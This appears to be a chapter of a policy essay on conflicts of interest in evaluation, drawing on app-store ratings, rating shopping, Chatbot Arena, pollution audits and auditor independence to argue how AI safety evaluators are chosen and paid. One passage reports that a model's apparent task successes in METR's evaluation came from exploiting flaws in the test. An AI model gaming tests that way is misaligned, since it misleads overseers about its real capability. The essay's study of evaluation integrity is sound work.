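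The number of rejections doesn't show how many bad apps got through. To estimate that, someone would have to recheck a random sample of approved apps, and Apple's transparency report contains no such test. The report shows that reviewers mostly catch violations of the performance rules, which cover matters such as crashes and unfinished apps. They cited those rules in 1.35 million rejections and the safety rules in 151,159. Apple also removed 90,608 apps for fraud and 360 for sexual content.

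### Age ratings from the developer's own answers

Google Play gets its age ratings through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which is run jointly by ratings boards including the ESRB and PEGI. The developer answers one questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and similar content. Software converts the answers into a rating for each region under the local board's standards. Nobody has to look at the app before the rating appears, although the boards can later check the app and correct the rating.

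Apple assigns age ratings using its own questionnaire for developers, and its reviewers can change the result. Until July 2025 the ratings were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Apple then replaced the top two with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and added questions on subjects such as medical content and parental controls. It also told developers to consider what their AI assistants and chatbots might produce, and gave them until 31 January 2026 to answer the new questions.

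The best comparison of the two approaches is from 2013, when Google let developers pick their own ratings and rarely checked them. Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Is This App Safe for Children?*, matched 1,464 games that were in both stores and treated Apple's ratings as correct. On Android, 9.7% of the games were rated too low and 18.1% too high, which suggests that developers weren't mostly lying to reach more children. Some had misunderstood what the ratings meant and gave games such as chess a high rating because they thought young children couldn't play them.

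The low ratings still mattered to parents. Thirty-five games that Apple rated 12+ were labelled suitable for everyone on Android.

Although Apple checked more than Google did, it still applied its own standard leniently, so its ratings were an imperfect benchmark too. Its published policy put frequent, intense horror and frequent strong language at 17+, but Chen and colleagues found that Apple rated such games 12+ in practice. The lower rating gave the games a larger audience. The data can't show whether Apple was lenient on purpose.

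More recent audits have looked specifically for doubtful age ratings and found many. In December 2024 two child-safety groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, reported that they had examined about 800 apps in Apple's store over 24 hours and judged more than 200 unsuitable for the ages on their labels. This shows that outsiders could find hundreds of doubtful ratings in a day, but the proportion can't be applied to the whole store because the groups concentrated on risky kinds of app.

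### Grok and the undressing apps

In July 2025 xAI added a sexualised animated companion to Grok. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that the app was rated 12+ in Apple's store. Around the new year, users of Musk's social network X began using Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Neither company did so that month, and neither publicly explained why at the time.

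The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, then searched the stores for other apps that could do the same thing. It found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to the *TTP Report* (2026), which its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, published in January. Apple's rules ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Google's rules specifically ban apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke.

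Some of the apps also had ratings for children. According to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*, Apple rated DreamFace 9+ and Google rated it 13+. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google said it had suspended several.

Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026), from April, reports that the stores were still approving some of these apps and sometimes directing users to them through advertisements and search suggestions. Google replied that it investigates reported violations and takes "appropriate action". Apple removed 15 more apps and contacted the developers of six others, according to *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

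Hurried review seems a more likely reason for the approvals than the stores' commission, because a developer can present an undressing app as an ordinary photo editor. The apps in the January report had earned about $117 million in total, so even at 30% the two stores' combined share would have been about $35 million, a trivial amount for either company. But hurried review doesn't excuse the search results, because anyone at Apple or Google could have found some of these apps by typing "nudify" into the store.

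The commercial stake matters more for Grok itself. In August 2025 xAI had sued Apple, alleging that its App Store rankings favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Apple builds into the iPhone. Apple looked weak for leaving Grok up, but removing it would have looked like retaliation for the lawsuit. Google had a similar problem because its Gemini competes with Grok. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether either company decided purely on the merits.

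### What the new laws change

Several American states have passed app-store accountability laws, starting with Utah in March 2025. Texas's law requires stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age. An appeals court lifted the block in May 2026, and in July the Supreme Court allowed Texas to keep enforcing the law while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*).

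Under the Texas law, developers still rate their own apps. The law forbids them from knowingly misstating a rating but does not appoint anyone independent to check, so it makes parents rely more heavily on labels that may be wrong.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act deals with the stores' market power. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other stores, and it forbids Apple and Google to favour their own products in rankings. Apple still gives every iPhone app a basic review, called notarisation, which covers malware, fraud and whether the app works as described but omits most content rules. This is close to the separation that the judge in the Epic case thought possible. Apple announced further changes for EU apps in 2026.

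People can easily mistake a narrow check for an endorsement. In February 2025 AltStore PAL, a rival store, released a pornography app that had passed Apple's notarisation and advertised it as approved by Apple. Apple objected that it did not approve of the app. An AI company could likewise present an evaluator's test for one danger as an endorsement of its model, so the evaluator should get the company to agree in advance on how it may describe the result.

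### Two faults that need different remedies

App-store ratings can suffer from false information or from a conflict of interest, and the two are easy to confuse. IARC's boards take no commission on the apps they rate, but a false answer on the questionnaire can produce a wrong rating. Apple, whose reviewers can check the answers, earns money when the app sells.

The remedy for unreliable answers is to verify some and penalise developers who lie, as the ESRB does when it tests games after release. Checkers can also use software to decide which apps to examine. Chen and colleagues built a program that predicted Apple's ratings from app descriptions and user reviews, and in tests at least about 94% of its predictions for each age band were right. But it learned from Apple's ratings, so it would have copied any leniency in them.

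Even if the store checked apps better, it would still have a commercial stake in them. To counter that, someone who gets no share of the sales would need to recheck a sample of approved apps, publish the error rate and hear complaints from users as well as developers.

Both weaknesses can occur in AI evaluation. An evaluator that relies on a company's own description of its safeguards has the first, even if a charity funds it. An evaluator that sells other services to the company it rates may have the second. A cloud provider that vets AI models and then sells access to them does have it. Amazon, for instance, has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Giving Amazon's testers more time with the model would not change what Amazon earns from selling it.

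## Deciding who chooses the evaluator

AI companies can usually choose who evaluates their models, unlike app developers, who cannot choose who reviews their apps. This choice can improve a company's results even if every evaluator is honest, because evaluators sometimes disagree and the company may decide whose answer the public sees.

### How honest raters can produce a biased result

Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 70 out of 100. Three honest raters test it separately, and each is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80, so each is right on average. But the company hires all three and publishes only the highest score. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of scores, 19 have a highest score of 80, seven have 70 and one has 60, so the published score averages 76.7.

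The effect on whether a model passes is larger. If the pass mark is 75, a single rater would wrongly pass this model a third of the time, while the company's method would pass it 70% of the time. No rater has lied, and a check of their bank accounts would find nothing improper.

This is *rating shopping*, which means seeking several ratings or raters and using only the favourable ones. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed a theory of it in 2009 to help explain why credit ratings had been so wrong before the financial crisis. A bank that sells a bond pays an agency such as Moody's to rate the risk of default, and generally decides which ratings to publish. In their article for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp point out that bond issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without obviously inflating them, and they wanted to know what had changed.

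They answered that the products had become more complex. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond, so the seller gains little by hiding any of them, and publishing them all reassures buyers. Agencies disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, so the best rating is further above the average. Beyond some level of complexity, the seller profits more by hiding the lower ratings. In the example above, if the raters' errors were one point instead of ten, shopping would add less than a point to the score.

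The evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Complex debt bundles defaulted more often than simple corporate bonds with the same rating. But that would also have happened if every agency had underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once, and Skreta and Veldkamp accept that several causes probably played a part. Their theory also depends on buyers not realising that the seller is shopping for ratings. A reader who knew that a company had tried three raters could discount the published score, so companies should disclose how many they tried.

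AI evaluations are more like the mortgage bundles than the simple bonds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that there are no agreed technical standards for testing the most advanced models and that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. Honest evaluators can therefore disagree widely, so a company can benefit from shopping among them.

A company can also choose a lenient evaluator before any testing takes place. If one evaluator's usual method tends to find fewer problems, the company can hire only that evaluator and publish the whole report. Disclosing the number of evaluators wouldn't reveal this, because there was only one. To detect it, readers would need to see how different evaluators had scored the same models in the past.

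### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The same trick works with one rater and many versions of a product. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Software turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies had entered several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

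The researchers entered two identical copies of a model to see how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also ran simulations, but their paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

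Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It dismissed the simulated gains because they depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. Arena estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes against its rival, compared with about 57% for a 50-point lead.

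The operators rightly say that a version that scored well by chance will fall in the rankings as people keep voting. But the overlapping margins don't refute the researchers' point that a company can exploit chance differences by choosing among versions.

Private testing also teaches a company what the Arena's visitors like, and new votes don't undo that advantage. The operators consider this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable only if visitors' tastes match what other users need and the company releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would. Llama 4 took second place with a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download.

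Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that in their first reply the operators ignored the incentive to cherry-pick. He added that the public could have learned from the hidden scores how well companies were really doing.

Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions, which it can use for training. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators replied that the gain on the Arena itself might be different because this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

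Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result. But the operators did not deny the private testing. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The operators promised a smaller change. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, they would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 versions would have triggered that label, but a company that tested ten could still withhold nine scores without getting the label.

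Safety evaluators have more reason than the Arena to insist on publishing every result. People keep voting on the Arena after a model's release, but an outside safety test often happens only once. If a company submits five versions of a safeguard and reports only the best result, no later votes will correct that result.

### Common Sense Media and the companies it rates

Common Sense Media mostly tests products that anyone can use, so it doesn't need an AI company's permission. But it has become closer to several companies whose products it rates.

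In January 2024, Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI. Kelly reports in *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* that the two would write guidelines and teaching materials for families, and would use Common Sense's ratings and standards to choose "family-friendly" chatbots for part of OpenAI's store for customised chatbots. Through the partnership, OpenAI could offer parents a name they already trusted, and Common Sense could reach ChatGPT's users.

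Two years later, on 9 January 2026, the partners merged their competing California ballot measures on children and AI into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, the measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, limit companion chatbots for minors and undergo independent safety audits. The auditors would notify the state's attorney general of risks to children. Common Sense planned to pursue these protections through the legislature or the November ballot.

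Reporting to the attorney general would make it harder for a company to hide a bad audit. But the two organisations did not specify in their announcement who would choose the auditors. If the company chose, it could still look for a lenient auditor, and the attorney general would receive only that auditor's report.

Then, on 5 May 2026, Common Sense launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to set safety standards for children's use of AI, test products against them and publish the results. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the Institute's annual budget as $20 million. The money comes from wealthy individuals and charitable foundations, but also from Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The Institute acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests.

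The Institute promises that its funders will not influence its findings. Common Sense Media says the Institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has full editorial control over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations cannot serve on its board of advisers, but former ones can, and one adviser used to run AI work at both Apple and Google. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense's AI work, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests or results and that "we get yelled at all the time" by companies it rates.

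The firewall addresses direct interference, probably the easiest kind of influence to prohibit, but it doesn't stop a funder from leaving after a bad rating. The Institute wants companies to adopt its standards, and Reed said it was dealing directly with their top people and wanted them involved from the outset. This may well make products safer, but it also gives the Institute a reason to choose standards that companies will accept.

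Hendrix lists Common Sense's ratings for four well-known AI products, all published by 21 May 2026. The ChatGPT-5 rating must date from August 2025 or later, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that month.

| Product | Developer | Institute funder in May 2026? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate risk |
| ChatGPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | High risk |
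| Gemini for schools | Google | No | High risk |
| Grok | xAI | No | Unacceptable risk |

The funders' products did somewhat better, but shuffling these four ratings at random among the products would give the two funders a result at least this good one time in three. There are also innocent explanations. Grok had been at the centre of the scandal over undressing images, and a company that takes more care over children may be more willing to pay for research on their safety.

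The "high risk" rating for ChatGPT-5 is evidence that OpenAI's support did not secure a favorable rating, but it doesn't show what Common Sense would have written without that support. The ratings alone also don't show whether the funding or the rating came first, since a company might have decided to fund the Institute after seeing its rating.

The film study by Waguespack and Sorenson could detect favouritism because it had more than 2,000 films and a separate measure of their content. A similar study of AI ratings would need many more products, tests by someone the developers don't fund, and the dates when each rating and donation were agreed. Until such a study is done, nobody can use the ratings to show whether the firewall works.

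### When companies write the guidance

A company can also influence an evaluation by helping to decide what counts as a good one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, developers bring evaluators in at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and evaluators get only the minimum information they need. The report leaves the developer to judge which times and depths those are and how much information evaluators need.

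The report calls for independent judgement from evaluators but sets no conflict-of-interest rules. It even allows some open-ended assessments to come from the developer's own staff, provided those staff are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Internal reviewers can be useful, but an outsider who read that a model had passed a "third-party assessment" would not expect the assessors to work for the developer.

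Much of the Forum's technical advice is nevertheless sound. The Forum tells reviewers to watch for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or who keep favourable data and dismiss the rest. An evaluator could quote those passages to a member company that did either.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is mainly about the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to use the strongest credible set-up when measuring what a model can do.

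This advice doesn't obviously favour OpenAI. A stronger harness makes a model look more capable, which helps sales, but also more dangerous, which may delay a release. Some of the other advice would lower a flattering score. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

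OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a reasonable way to find out what OpenAI's customers can do with the models. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, and a harness built by one competitor may work best with that competitor's models. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the comparison in a harness that none of the companies built.

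The playbook also warns, correctly, that giving a simulated attacker too large a budget can overstate a danger. But if the company decides how much a real attacker could spend, it can set the figure low and make its safeguards look better without improving them. The evaluator should set the budget and explain why, or show how the result changes across several budgets.

OpenAI hopes that its recommendations will inform national and international standards. It has relevant experience, and a standard written without developers might require impossible tests. But a company's advice has more influence once it becomes part of a standard that applies to everyone. Whoever writes the final standard should mark which requirements came from companies, and invite evaluators those companies have never hired to challenge those requirements.

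### The fight over acceptable evaluators

In 2026 the White House took up the question of who should evaluate AI models. President Trump had issued an order asking companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing them. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not release the framework, its measures or a start date.

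*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers had read the framework's rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Secrecy may be justified for individual test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to answer them, but it is much harder to justify for the rules about who does the testing and what happens after a failure. Keeping those rules secret also gives the companies that have read them a head start.

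Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the public accord six companies signed on 29 September calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore meet the accord's terms with very different assessments. One might even hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions.

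OpenAI has already presented the four assessors it chose in November as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but a company that chose four undemanding assessors could make the same claim.

According to Stan, the deadlines published in December give companies until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring their auditors. An auditor hired first could criticise weak standards before they become final. But the company will also have to choose its auditor before anyone knows what the audit will measure, and may find it easier to agree on a narrow scope later.

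A White House official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that the leading companies needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, replied in effect that goodwill was not enough. A consensus would prevent the companies from picking whichever rival standard suits them, but it could also produce a single standard that they are all comfortable with.

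Links to effective altruism might lead an evaluator to overstate risks, but a panel that excluded everyone with such links would not be neutral if it kept people who think the danger is exaggerated. A better approach is to have evaluators with different expectations agree, before the test, on which results would change their minds.

Musk's proposal that American and Chinese companies review each other's models would at least bring in reviewers with the skill and motive to find faults. Some people told Curi that competition made such reviews unlikely. A company would have to show its most valuable work to a rival, and might dismiss any criticism as sabotage. Reviewers who expect to be reviewed in turn might also go easy on each other. The proposal would work better for checking a few agreed facts, such as whether a safeguard was running, than for reaching an overall verdict.

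Consultancies are used to handling confidential information, and most have no connection with effective altruism. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes and how much its answers vary. A consultancy may be well placed to find such faults, but it may also hope to sell other services to the AI company it evaluates (see the discussion of Accenture in the next section).

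### Four ways to choose

The company can pick its own evaluator. This is quick and lets the company choose expertise suited to the danger, which matters because few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. It can also produce honest results if the company announces the evaluator and the tests in advance and commits to publishing the findings, whatever they are. The company should also disclose which evaluators it approached and turned down. Otherwise it can drop a difficult evaluator during negotiations, when there is no report yet for it to publish.

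Under a second arrangement, the company picks its evaluator from an approved list. The list can exclude evaluators who lack skill, security or independence, and smaller companies don't have to investigate every candidate themselves. But it doesn't prevent rating shopping. If all three raters in the opening example were on the list, the company could still hire them all and publish an average of 76.7 for a model that deserved 70. Whoever controls the list also gains power over the market, so they need to publish their criteria and let rejected evaluators appeal.

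A regulator can instead assign the evaluator. The company then can't shop for a favourable evaluator, and the evaluator has less reason to worry about whether the same company will choose it again. The regulator can send a biologist to one company and a computer security team to another. Assigning evaluators works only if the regulator is itself competent and independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted to favour or punish a developer could do so through its choice of evaluator.

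A lottery also removes that discretion. In the example, randomly drawn raters give an average score of 70, and neither the company nor an official can steer the result by choosing the rater. The next section describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which a reform that included randomly assigning auditors made pollution reports more accurate. But a lottery doesn't make individual raters more precise. Each rater in the example would still be off by ten points two-thirds of the time, so for an important decision it would be better to draw two and publish both scores.

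The main obstacle to a lottery is the shortage of evaluators. A fair draw needs several who can do the same job, and an interpretability company shouldn't be chosen to judge a biological weapons test. Separate draws for each type of risk would help, and the regulator could assign an evaluator where only one or two are qualified. A company may have a good reason to refuse the evaluator it draws, such as a security problem or a conflict of interest. It should have to give the reason publicly and convince someone outside the company, because with an unlimited right of refusal it could keep drawing until it got the evaluator it wanted.

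## Deciding who pays the evaluator

A lottery can stop a company from choosing its evaluator, but someone still has to pay the evaluator. If the company pays and can decide each year whether to continue, it can punish an unwelcome report by no longer paying, without breaking any promise about independence.

### What one adverse report can cost

In this illustrative example, an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from testing one AI company's models. The company has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an adverse one. The evaluator values each dollar due next year at 90 cents today.

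Suppose the evaluator always reports favourably. The relationship is then worth this year's $2 million plus a 90% chance of having the same relationship a year from now, discounted by 0.9. If V is that value in millions of dollars:

V = 2 + (0.9 × 0.9 × V), so V = 2 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 10.5

An adverse report cuts the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, so it costs the evaluator 0.9 × 0.4 × $10.5 million, or about $3.8 million. That is almost two years' profit from the client. If the company were equally likely to renew after either kind of report, an adverse report would cost the evaluator nothing, even though the company would still be paying it.

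A promise that no payment depends on the findings therefore protects independence less than it seems to. An evaluator can receive its whole fee in advance and still lose $3.8 million in later contracts.

An evaluator also has a reputation to protect. If being caught in a false report would cost it $50 million in other business, even a purely selfish evaluator would report honestly once the chance of being caught passed about 8%. But outsiders can rarely repeat a test on an unreleased model, so the real chance may be lower than that. Many evaluators would publish the adverse report anyway and accept the loss. Over the years, though, they would lose more contracts than lenient evaluators, who would come to do more of the work.

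### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that such incentives change reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment run with the regulator.

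Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audits under the existing system were unreliable, despite safeguards that might seem sufficient for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and rechecked them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

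The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. For each plant under the new rules, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In such *back-checks*, a second party repeats part of an evaluation to see whether the first result holds. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

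Near the end of the second year, the colleges made similar surprise visits to plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Plants responded to the new rules by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

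Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, which makes it hard to argue that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. A stricter comparison, which also adjusts for the pollution the colleges measured, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to be convincing on its own.

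The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much central payment contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had their own effect. But they did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence for a separate effect of back-checks is weaker still.

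The parts probably depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but lets the fee fall below the cost of the work, the auditor may invent the readings. If the fee is generous but there are no back-checks, the auditor can take a bribe on top of the fee. Someone who copied only the central pool could not expect the Gujarat results.

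The experiment also doesn't settle who should pay into the pool. The researchers raised the money for theirs, so the plants paid nothing. AI companies that paid into a pool might threaten to leave it or lobby for a smaller one, and the experiment can't show how well evaluators would resist that pressure.

Back-checks of AI evaluations would also be harder. Half of the Gujarat back-checks took place within ten days of the audit, at the same chimneys and pipes. To allow a similar check, an AI company would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the evaluator tested and the software around it.

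### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating offers a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. Jiang and colleagues recount that Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. S&P followed in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

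*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying S&P, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

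This study is better evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment because the agency and the benchmark stayed the same. But it rests on one agency's switch, and other things may have changed at S&P around 1974. It also shows that the ratings rose, but doesn't quite show that they got worse.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that ratings improved when issuers paid for them. An agency with a contract to rate a company can learn things that the company doesn't tell the public, so a higher rating may reflect good private news. In the paper's data, optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. Those agencies also became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults.

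Both studies could be right, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and also rate it more favorably. The low-quality bonds in the study by Jiang and colleagues may be those for which private information matters most. The study's finding about larger expected fees is harder to explain that way. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings from an agency that issuers paid with ratings from one that investors paid. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

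For AI, the argument about private information supports giving evaluators access, but it doesn't show that the company they evaluate has to pay them. Moody's and S&P got both their information and their fees through the same contract. An AI company can open its records to an evaluator that takes no money from it, as Anthropic has done with METR.

### Drug trials and the limits of checking the method

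Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

The reviewers found little difference between the manufacturers' studies and the others on the usual checks for bias, except that the manufacturers' studies more often had satisfactory *blinding*, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The sponsors' advantage may come from decisions those checks largely miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or not publishing a disappointing trial.

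None of the papers assigned sponsors at random, so the money may not have caused all of the difference. Manufacturers might, for instance, mainly fund trials of products that already look promising. The review is good evidence that sponsored studies report more favourable results, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap the money causes. It also suggests that technical quality alone is not enough to judge an AI evaluation, because a company could steer an evaluator towards an easy question and the evaluator could still run the test perfectly.

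### Why auditors cannot sell their clients everything

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example charged nothing for its tests but made $2 million a year selling the same company other services. An adverse report that put that business at risk in the same way would still cost the evaluator $3.8 million. An evaluator that tests for free can therefore have as strong a conflict of interest as one that charges a high fee.

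American lawmakers acted on this problem after Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. If Andersen upset Enron's managers, it could lose the other work as well as the audit. An auditor that also designs a client's accounting system has a further problem, because it later has to judge its own work.

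The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still do tax work for these clients if a committee of the client's board approves it. That committee now also hires the auditor, so managers have less control, but the client still pays. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although, according to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it.

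The evidence that selling services other than auditing had distorted audits was mixed. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such purchases did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. The case for the ban rests partly on appearance. Investors couldn't tell whether $27 million had affected Andersen's judgement, and the ban meant they wouldn't have the same doubt about other auditors.

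### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same problem. Anthropic announced the arrangement in September 2026 and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, or how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

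Anthropic pays for the work directly. But as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from government. Anthropic says neither source exists yet. That's a fair reason to start with direct payment, though it would be more convincing if the company gave a date by which direct payment would end.

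The $1 billion from Anthropic averages $200 million a year. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so losing that money would hardly threaten the whole firm. The loss could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations. Anyone judging the arrangement would need to know how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic and whether its managers' bonuses depend on keeping the contract.

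Accenture's own $1 billion creates a different interest. Accenture is investing so much in the new service that it presumably hopes to sell it to other AI companies too, and they will notice how it treats Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% after the announcement, so investors seem to have expected the partnership to be profitable.

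The older commercial ties between Anthropic and Accenture are harder to defend. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a business group to bring its Claude models to large companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment at the time. The companies planned a joint product for heads of corporate technology, and Accenture now markets Cyber.AI, a security platform that the two launched together.

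Accenture therefore makes money when its clients trust Claude. An adverse safety finding could reduce that income even if Anthropic accepted the finding and renewed the evaluation contract. This is a stronger conflict than the one in the opening example, because Accenture could lose business without Anthropic doing anything.

Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. It probably will, particularly in finding faults that appear in ordinary office use. But Accenture could contribute that knowledge as an adviser while another organisation decided what the results meant. Accenture currently seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business.

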